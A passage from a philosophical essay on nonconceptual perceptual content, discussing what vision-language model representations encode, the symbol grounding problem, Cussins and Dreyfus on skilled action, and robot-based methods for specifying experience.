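Concepts have to connect these two parts, and Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, explains how they might. We can infer "Abe flies" from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", and the same procedure works if we replace "sparrow" with "robin", because it doesn't depend on what the premises are about. Shea calls this non-content-specific computation. But when someone sees an arrangement of fur and whiskers and thinks "that's a cat", the step is good only because those shapes usually belong to cats. The rule for cats doesn't help us recognise trains. This is content-specific computation, and Shea thinks that a basic network trained to label pictures mostly does this kind.

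Concepts take part in both kinds. The concept *cat* is linked to what cats look like, and we can also use it in any inference we like. Shea notes that perception also sorts things into categories, but he thinks these categories are not by themselves parts of thoughts, because we can't freely recombine them.

Shea's distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific steps doesn't match the distinction between nonconceptual and conceptual content. Someone who infers "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog" makes a content-specific step between two conceptual thoughts. Marr's filter does the same arithmetic on every row of numbers, so as arithmetic it isn't content-specific, yet the state it produces is one of the best examples of nonconceptual content. Shea's distinction is about how a system uses its representations, and it explains why a network might represent a shape very precisely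 and still be unable to reason about it.

### What the numbers in a vision model represent

Most current models that answer questions about pictures have three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers or more. A connector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and word vectors together, layer by layer, and produces an answer. Some newer models leave out the encoder. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one, Gemma 4 12B Unified, which uses a single simple step to send 280 picture vectors straight to the language model.

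In networks that classify pictures, the early layers typically respond to edges and blobs, later ones to contours and textures, and still later ones to parts of objects. So something like Marr's first step appears without anyone programming it, and none of the states in these layers has to correspond to a word.

Colours illustrate the difference between vectors and words. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared eleven vision encoders with the way people grade colours. In all but two, the match with people weakened towards the output. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. In the early layers, the distances between the vectors for colour names partly matched how different the colours look to people. By the last layer, from which the model predicts the next word, the match had fallen by about 80% on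 two of the sets of names, though it held up better on a third. The models seem to represent graded differences among colours early on and lose many of them nearer the output.

Researchers usually discover what a vector carries by training a *probe*, a simple formula for predicting some fact from the vector. A successful probe shows only that the fact can be read off the vector, as a tree's age can be read off its rings. It doesn't establish that the early vectors represent shades for which the model has no concept. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe can tell an object's usual colour from the vectors for a black-and-white picture. This recalls the grey banana that looked slightly yellow, but it doesn't show that the model represents the pictured banana *as* yellow. The vectors might just carry information about what kind of thing is in the picture,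 which would be a good guide to its usual colour.

A better test is to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They showed three models simple graphs with up to sixteen coloured shapes on a grid. When they replaced the vectors for one graph with those for another, the models often answered as if they had received the other graph. So the models use these vectors, and can go wrong by using them. This is a much better reason to say that the vectors have content than the fact that they vary with the picture.

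### How much detail reaches the language layers

Tartaglini and colleagues also investigated why the models made mistakes. In all three models, their probes could read the position of every shape from the vision encoder. The probes were less accurate in the language layers, and in LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy fell sharply and didn't recover. When Llama 3.2 listed the positions itself, it was right 91% of the time for the simplest graphs and about 20% of the time for the most crowded ones. Apparently, it had encoded the positions but couldn't report them.

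Supplying the correct positions in words improved the two weaker models' answers to most of the simple questions. But it made the answers worse when the graphs had up to 128 points and the questions were about the whole pattern, such as which of two clusters a point belonged to. Perhaps this is because a pattern of points, like Heck's mental map of Boston, is hard to use as a list. Further training on up to 100,000 examples raised the models' scores from 54–67% to 78–86%.

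Detail can also be lost elsewhere. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) distinguishes two ways the connector can lose it, by discarding information or by making vectors for different things too alike. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the vision encoder itself is still a serious weakness when models read charts. The simplicity of the graphs in Tartaglini's experiment may partly explain the perfect positions.

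But a good deal of evidence suggests that models often carry the detail and don't use it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two models about the colour, material or shape of things in photographs. A model might answer that a red traffic light was green. They estimated that the vectors still favoured the right answer in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's (77.5% and 61% on cautious assumptions). Making the models attend more to the object in question corrected twice as large a share of these errors as of the others. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that one model did better when its early picture vectors skipped the middle layers and went straight to the last, but the same shortcut ruined its processing of words.

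Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, explain much of the gap by whether the model has a name for what it has to compare. Models saw a marked shape in one picture and had to find it among four in another. Some of the shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and the others were squiggles that a computer had drawn at random. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the percentages for two sizes of one model, Qwen3-VL:

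| Model and shapes | Answering at once | Reasoning in words first | Comparing the vectors directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, familiar shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Smaller, squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Larger, familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Larger, squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The smaller model could barely match the squiggles, although its vectors distinguished them fairly well. Reasoning in words made the larger model worse at squiggles, apparently because it generated misleading descriptions of them. People did something similar when they silently named the duck/rabbit drawing and then couldn't find the rabbit in their mental image.

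These models resemble the viewer who sees red27 and red29 and can only call them both "red". But she can point to the two chips and say that they differ, so the fine detail guides what she says even though she has no names for it. In the smaller model, the detail often guided nothing. It was more like the speaker's tacit grammar, except that the grammar controls how the speaker talks.

The limitation doesn't seem permanent. Teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles improved their matching a good deal. Training them on the matching task improved it more, and that improvement didn't depend on finding names for the shapes. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models learned a shortcut through language in their usual training, and that their design doesn't force them to take it. These experiments used fairly small models whose vectors outsiders can inspect, so the strongest commercial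 models may lose less. Within the Qwen family, larger models made better use of their vectors.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that putting the question before the picture changes the vectors a model uses to represent the objects in the picture. On Raftopoulos and Müller's definition, this would count against calling the changed vectors nonconceptual, but on the more usual definition it doesn't settle whether they are.

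### Whether the numbers mean anything to the machine

The vectors can carry more detail than the model has words for, and training can put this detail to use, but it may still mean nothing to the model. Vincent Müller, who has also written with Raftopoulos, illustrates the problem in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (2005). He imagines a camera that turns light into a string of on and off charges. People can interpret the string as a picture of a chair, but it is unclear how it could become one for the machine. If the machine can only relate these symbols to other symbols, nothing seems to give them meaning. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

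Müller explains the problem through Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. He might give perfect answers without understanding any of them, and Searle thinks a computer is in the same position. Some critics replied that a computer in a robot, with cameras and microphones, could connect its symbols to the world. Searle answered, and Müller agrees, that the signals from the cameras would be "just more Chinese" to the man.

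But babies do learn to see, so Müller asks what must be built in for people to solve this problem. He thinks that a baby needs at least a drive to learn about an outside world, an awareness of which sense a signal comes from, and some structure in the signal that lets her pick out objects. As a comparison, he describes astronomers who detect a pattern in radio waves from space but can't tell what it means, however carefully they study it. Someone watching a badly tuned television can still make out rough shapes, because the signal reaches her already arranged spatially. Müller concludes that an innate part of the visual system must produce something like the television picture. The baby needs this output to acquire her first concepts, so its content is nonconceptual.

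This is a strong argument that creatures who learn concepts need something nonconceptual to start with, and it adds to what Roskies said about learning. It is weaker evidence that the starting point must be innate, because networks that begin with random connection strengths also come to respond to edges. Their designers sometimes build in assumptions, for example that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, but the networks learn to respond to edges through training.

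It is also hard to say what Müller's television picture has that a computer couldn't have. If he means that neighbouring places in the scene must have neighbouring places in the representation, a computer can arrange its memory that way. If he means that the system must treat the representation as spatial, for example by reaching to the left for things on the left, what matters is how the system uses it. Müller allows that the visual part of the mind may work by manipulating symbols according to rules.

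Cappelen and Dever (2021) offer a different reply to the Chinese room in *Making AI Intelligible*. They argue that we should explain the content of a computer's states by its history and its other relations to things outside it. In their example, a program gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Nothing in the program's arithmetic makes this number about credit, and with different training the same program might have predicted people's favourite films. The number is about her creditworthiness partly because the program learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Similarly, a vector may represent a curved edge because of how training on pictures of curved edges shaped the network. This approach also helps with Schweizer's machine, whose two readings are equally good only if we ignore where the machine came from and what it is connected to.

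Cappelen and Dever leave aside whether computers are conscious, so their answer covers what a state is about but not whether it means anything *to* the system. Müller and Searle could say that Lucie's score is about Lucie in the way that a fuel gauge is about a tank. Only this form of the argument still applies to neural networks, because they can have a state that varies with a shade or a shape without having a name for it, and they can learn to act on such states. Whether a shade *looks* any way to them is a separate question, which better probes or scores would not settle.

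Part of the remaining doubt is about consciousness, and would apply equally to a machine that had only concepts. Another part is about what the systems in these experiments do. Müller's baby wants to find out about the things around her, and she can turn her head, crawl round a chair or pick up a ball. The models received a still picture and a question, both chosen by someone else, and gave an answer. They couldn't move to get a better view of an unclear shape.

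## Skilled action, and specifying content with robots

Adrian Cussins thinks that people's ability to act on what they see helps determine the content of their experience. On his view, an experience presents the world partly by giving the perceiver a sense of how to act on it. He holds that experiences go well or badly, as actions do, rather than being true or false like beliefs.

### Knowing one's speed without a number

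In a 2003 chapter, Cussins describes how he used to ride his motorcycle through London, sometimes very fast. Debarry reports in *Conteúdos da experiência perceptual e as demandas da racionalidade* that a police officer once stopped him and asked whether he knew how fast he was going. In one sense he did, since he had been adjusting his speed as the road changed, and he held himself as responsible for these adjustments as for his judgments. But he couldn't have given the officer a number. Reading 50 on the speedometer lets a rider infer that he is breaking a limit of 30, but he can know that he is going dangerously fast without looking at it, and show this in how he rides.

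Peacocke's viewer doesn't have a number either, since she sees how far away a wall is but not in metres. But on Peacocke's account, her experience is accurate only if the wall really is at that distance. Cussins drops this condition. He says people commit themselves to a thought by judging it true, and to an experience by acting on it. A way of riding is good if it suits the bend, the surface and the traffic, and Cussins thinks experience is judged by standards like these.

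Cussins uses this idea to answer McDowell, who had described a skilled cyclist rounding a bend. The cyclist's movements are exactly right for keeping his balance, but he needn't have any reasons for making them. McDowell thought nonconceptual experiences would lead to judgments in the same unreasoned way. Cussins replies with the story of a Russian piano teacher who told her pupil that what they had heard at a Schubert concert wasn't Schubert. To explain, she sat down and played the music as she thought it should go. Her playing drew on a great deal of knowledge and was open to criticism, so Cussins counts it as a reason in McDowell's own demanding sense.

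Debarry doubts that McDowell would agree, since McDowell thinks only conceptual content can support a judgment. The story may not favour Cussins anyway, because the pupil may need some concept of Schubert's style to hear what is right about the playing.

It is also hard to accept that truth has no place in experience. Suppose fog makes the road seem to go by more slowly than it does. The rider takes a bend at 50 as if he were doing 35, and gets round because the road is dry. He rode successfully, but his experience seems to have been wrong about his speed. Cussins could reply that the error would show up in action on a wet day, when the rider would crash. But the natural explanation of the crash would be that his experience misrepresented his speed.

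Daniel Hutto looks to biology for standards other than truth. His *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* defends nonconceptual content without truth conditions, and explains a creature's simplest responses by what they are for. On this view, the rider in the fog would still have responded wrongly, even though he got round the bend.

### From abilities to concepts

Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, develops an idea he finds in Evans, that a theorist can specify the content of an experience by listing the perceiver's abilities. A woman sees a mug as something she can grasp, drink from or push off the table. She couldn't easily put all this into words. People similarly know how to raise the left hand to a point above the right ear without having a description of the movement. The content isn't itself an ability, any more than a thought about a mug is a mug. Whether it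 is true that there is a mug on the table still depends on the mug and the table, not on what she can do.

Abilities like these don't yet give her the idea of a thing that exists independently of her. Cussins imagines a sea creature that can detect only whether the water in front of it or behind it is warm or cold, and bubbly or clear. It can only swim forwards or backwards. We might describe its experience as "warm in front". Peter Strawson called such phrases feature-placing, because they report a feature of the surroundings, as "it's raining" does, without picking out a thing that has the feature.

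Cussins argues that experiences of this kind have no truth conditions. If "wet here" were true or false of a definite place, then "wet here and not wet here" would be a contradiction. But a creature that only detects wetness could accept both parts if there were both wetness and dryness around it. To contradict itself, it would have to keep track of one bounded place or thing and treat it as both wet and not wet.

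Cussins uses two measures to explain how a creature could get from such experiences to concepts. The first comes from how animals find their way. An animal's zone of competence is the set of places from which it can reach a goal without searching the whole territory. Cussins compares the zone with the territory:

$$R = \frac{\text{area of the zone of competence}}{\text{area of the whole territory}}$$

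Suppose the territory is a square kilometre and the animal can recognise things up to 100 metres away. If it can reach the goal only from places where it can see the goal, its zone is a circle of about 31,400 square metres, and $R$ is about 0.03. Now suppose it learns five landmarks, 100 metres apart, in a line leading away from the goal, and can go from each to the next one closer to the goal. Each landmark's circle overlaps the one before it, so it adds about 19,100 square metres, and $R$ rises to about 0.13. An animal that could reach the goal from anywhere would have an $R$ of 1.

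Cussins applies the same measure to experience. Each time the woman handles the mug, she lays down a "cognitive trail". Where trails cross, she can switch between actions, for example from pressing on something to picking it up. As the trails multiply, she can deal with the mug in more situations, and her grasp of it depends less on any one of them.

Even an $R$ of 1 isn't enough for a concept. People can recognise very contorted positions of their own bodies and reliably get back into them without having names for them. Cussins thinks that abilities become a concept only when something, usually a word, packages them as a unit. He calls this stabilisation and illustrates it with an example from Bruno Latour. Users of the early Kodak camera did their own coating and developing, so they dealt with its parts every time they took a picture. The later automatic camera had more parts but worked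 as one thing, as long as nobody opened it.

Sometimes people have to rework a concept before they can apply it to a new case. Cussins easily understood "my cousin Harry is a judge", because Harry was mature and cautious, as he expected judges to be. Then a young Frenchman said his girlfriend, who was in her early twenties, was training to be a judge. Cussins assumed the man had the wrong word, until he learned that people in France can train for the job. He had to change his understanding of judges before he could see that she would have the same property as Harry.

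On this theory, Evans's Generality Constraint holds only where both measures are high. Other contents represent the world without recombining freely, so Cussins denies that experience must meet the standards of thought.

The least convincing part of Cussins's account is how abilities are packaged into concepts. Borrowing an example from George Lakoff, he notes that we may think of John's anger as quivering and Jill's as a slow burn. Different abilities lie behind the two thoughts, and the word "angry" unites them. But a word that grouped abilities at random wouldn't express a concept, so there must be a reason to group these. The obvious reason, that John and Jill are both angry, takes the concept for granted. Cussins accepts that people could have grouped the abilities differently. He also says he is trying to show that such a theory is possible, and he doesn't argue that it is true.

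### Why Cussins preferred neural networks

Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, applied an earlier version of the theory to computers. Classical models explain what people do by relations among concepts, and between concepts and the parts of a system that sense and move, so they have no place for abilities that come before concepts. Cussins thought that neural networks call for a different kind of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that experience has ability-based content at the personal level and that a network underlies it at the subpersonal level. This pairing is attractive because a network can gradually get better at steering without anyone dividing the task into concepts.

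However, Marr's edge-finding calculation shows that a program's symbols needn't match anyone's concepts, so a model of the rider's abilities needn't be a network. Being a network isn't enough either, because the models that had trouble matching squiggles had no hands and so had none of the abilities that Cussins lists for the mug. A network that controls a body is a better candidate, but if it also came to recombine its abilities freely, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it had only implemented a symbolic system.

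### Dreyfus on absorbed skill

Hubert Dreyfus went further than Cussins, because he denied that absorbed skill depends on mental representations at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) traces his criticism of computational theories, first published in 1972, to phenomenology, a tradition that starts from careful description of experience. His argument against artificial intelligence runs roughly as follows:

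1. When a skilled person is absorbed in what she is doing, she responds directly to what the situation calls for, without applying concepts or consulting a representation of the situation.
2. A classical program can act only by working through explicit representations.
3. So a classical program leaves out what makes her action skilled.

Denehy (2015), in *The Space of Motivations*, gives the examples of someone reaching for a doorknob and a carpenter who finds one piece of wood suitable for a job. Dreyfus and Sean Kelly say that the body is directed at such things in a way that differs in kind from thinking about them. They call this motor intentionality.

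Some of the evidence comes from a patient known as DF, whose brain damage left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. She couldn't say how a slot was tilted, or match its tilt by holding up a card. But when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it the right way as she reached. Vision can therefore guide a hand without supporting a judgment. The case is weaker evidence about the content of experience, because DF apparently wasn't aware of the tilt that guided her. Denehy reinterprets the studies of DF and concludes that skilled movement is at least partly conceptual.

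### The exchange with McDowell

In his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus accused McDowell of falling for the "Myth of the Mental", the view that people are detached reasoners even when they are absorbed in acting. McDowell replied in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007, and each then answered the other again.

One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to make wild throws to first base when the play was easy and he had time to think. He still threw well when he had to act quickly. Dreyfus concluded that experts start using concepts when absorption breaks down, and that this makes them perform worse.

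McDowell answered that he had never thought of reason as detached. A person can exercise concepts in doing something without stepping back to think about it. When a woman catches a frisbee, she knows what she is doing and could say so if asked. A dog may catch a frisbee just as well, but without this knowledge. McDowell thinks the woman's catch puts into practice the concept of catching *this*.

Dreyfus admitted that he had been wrong to attribute a detached conception of reason to McDowell. He also allowed that people need to monitor their movements when they are learning a skill or solving a problem. McDowell granted that a skilled catcher doesn't use concepts of her separate arm and finger movements to guide them, and he said that his view could accommodate Dreyfus's description of absorbed action.

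They still disagreed about whether concepts are used during the catch or are only available afterwards. The woman's ability to answer a question doesn't settle this, just as a viewer's ability to think "that shade" doesn't show that she needed the concept to see the shade. Knoblauch's trouble doesn't settle it either. It shows that attending to a movement can spoil it, which McDowell can accept.

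Denehy thinks that each side has good arguments against the other, and proposes to explain much of what people do by motivations, which are neither reasons nor causes. The sight of lightning may move someone to expect thunder, to think that thunder is coming, or to look for shelter. Only the thought obviously requires concepts. Bergamin (2016), who stays closer to the original dispute, holds that practical content must be translated, in a sense, to become conceptual, but that human skill is "post-conceptual". A pianist who no longer needs the names of the notes would be an example.

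### Robots and explicit representations

The dispute between McDowell and Dreyfus doesn't depend on how computers work. Dreyfus's argument does include a claim about computers, that programs have to work through explicit representations, but some programs don't. In the early 1990s Rodney Brooks described robots that were controlled mostly through their interaction with the world and did little internal planning. Simple layers of control, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering, linked the robot's sensors to its movements. Brooks called this "intelligence without representation". The robots' controllers were still computers, so if his phrase was accurate, a system can use computation to move around a room without representing it.

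Newer robots learn much more complicated skills. In February 2025 the company Figure described Helix, which controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two neural networks. The slower network takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction, and produces a list of numbers seven to nine times a second. The faster network uses this list and the latest images to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second. Helix learned from about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely, without hand-written rules for tasks such as grasping a mug. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a system that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It first produces a short instruction in words, such as to pick up a plate, and then generates the movements as numbers.

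These systems support Dreyfus's criticism of rule-writing, since their engineers succeeded by not trying to write the skill down, but they count against any broader claim that computers can't have skills. They also suggest that explicit representations and no representations aren't the only options. If replacing the list of numbers from Helix's slower network with another made the robot reach for the wrong thing, that would be good reason to think the list represents what the robot is reaching for, even though it contains no words or rules. Human skill may work differently.

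Dreyfus found neural networks more promising than rules, but he doubted whether a network would generalise from its training as people do if it didn't share their bodies and needs. A robot with hands has some of what he thought was missing. But it doesn't get thirsty, so a mug matters to it only because it was trained to reach for mugs.

### Picking out a content that no sentence expresses

A theory needs a way to specify the content of the rider's or the carpenter's experience. For beliefs, a clause beginning with "that" usually works, as in "she believes that the mug is full". Ron Chrisley argued in *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) that this method fails for nonconceptual content, because the words in a that-clause express concepts and an experience with nonconceptual content isn't made of concepts. He thought we need to specify such content by drawing on the bodies and surroundings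 of the creatures that have it, and that building robots would help us do this.

Expressing a content differs from referring to it. The woman expresses a content when she says "the mug is full". She refers to one when she says "what you were thinking just now", and she can do this without knowing what the thought was or being able to express it. Having a content is different from both, since it requires being in a state that presents the world that way. Peacocke's scenarios and Cussins's lists of abilities refer to the contents of experiences, but reading the set of fillings that would make an experience of a wall accurate doesn't make the reader see a wall.

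Chrisley and Joel Parthemore proposed using pictures. A picture can refer to the content of an experience, or it can evoke it, by giving whoever looks at the picture an experience with much the same content. A single photograph isn't suitable, because seeing isn't like taking a photograph. The eye picks up fine detail only near the centre of the view, but people have some sense of the whole scene. Chrisley and Parthemore therefore wanted to generate the pictures with a robot that perceives and acts. The method has five steps:

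1. Choose an organism to model, which can be hypothetical, and assume that its experience at any moment depends on what it expects to see if it looks in other directions.
2. Have a robot that models the organism point its camera in one direction after another.
3. Let the robot build up, for each direction, an expectation of what the camera would receive there.
4. Assemble the expectations into one picture, with each in its proper place.
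5. Use the picture to specify the organism's experience at that moment.

A simple rule for the third step shows how the result can differ from a photograph. Let $e$ be the brightness that the robot expects in some direction, and $v$ the brightness that its camera receives when it looks there. Each look moves the expectation halfway towards what the camera receives:

$$e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{old}} + \frac{v - e_{\text{old}}}{2}$$

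Suppose a white mug with a brightness of 80 is on the robot's left, on a table with a brightness of 20, and the robot has come to expect 80 there. Someone takes the mug away while the camera is pointing right. The robot still expects 80 on the left, so the assembled picture still contains the mug. When the camera turns back, the expectation falls to 50, and after another look to 35. The mug fades from the picture over several looks, although it was removed all at once. The picture depicts how things are for the modelled organism, including the organism's errors.

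Each part of such a picture corresponds to a movement, because it shows what the organism would see if it turned that way. The method therefore fits well with Cussins's idea that experience involves a sense of what one can do. It also fits Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's theory that perceiving depends on a practical grasp of how our sensations would change if we moved.

Someone who looks straight at the picture's left edge sees it sharply, although the organism only expected something there. If the researchers blur the edge to allow for this, the viewer sees a blur, but the edge of our own view doesn't normally look blurred. The picture can therefore evoke the organism's experience only in part. It works better as a way of referring to the experience, together with an explanation of what the picture's parts stand for, like a map with a key.

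### Describing the content and having it

*Synthetic Phenomenology* distinguishes two projects that go by that name. One characterises the experiences that a machine has or models. The other uses a machine to help specify experiences, whether or not any machine has them. Chrisley and Parthemore pursue the second, using a robot. The robot needn't experience anything for this to work, just as a flight simulator can show what a pilot would see without seeing anything.

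If the method works, it shows that a computer can help to pick out nonconceptual content, and that a content isn't beyond computation merely because no that-clause expresses it. It doesn't show that a computer can have such content. The method is hard to check when the organism is hypothetical, because there is no experience to compare with the picture. The picture is correct only if experience depends on expectations in the way the first step assumes. Researchers could test that assumption on people, for example by removing an object while someone isn't looking at it and finding out whether the scene still seems to her to contain it.

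The robot's expectations may have content of their own, even if nobody assembles them into a picture. Suppose the robot reaches left for the mug that is no longer there. Its expectation about the table is wrong, and it needs no concept of a mug to have that expectation. But if the robot only stores the numbers for researchers to print and never acts on them, it cannot get anything wrong through its own actions, and the numbers are more like readings on a gauge.
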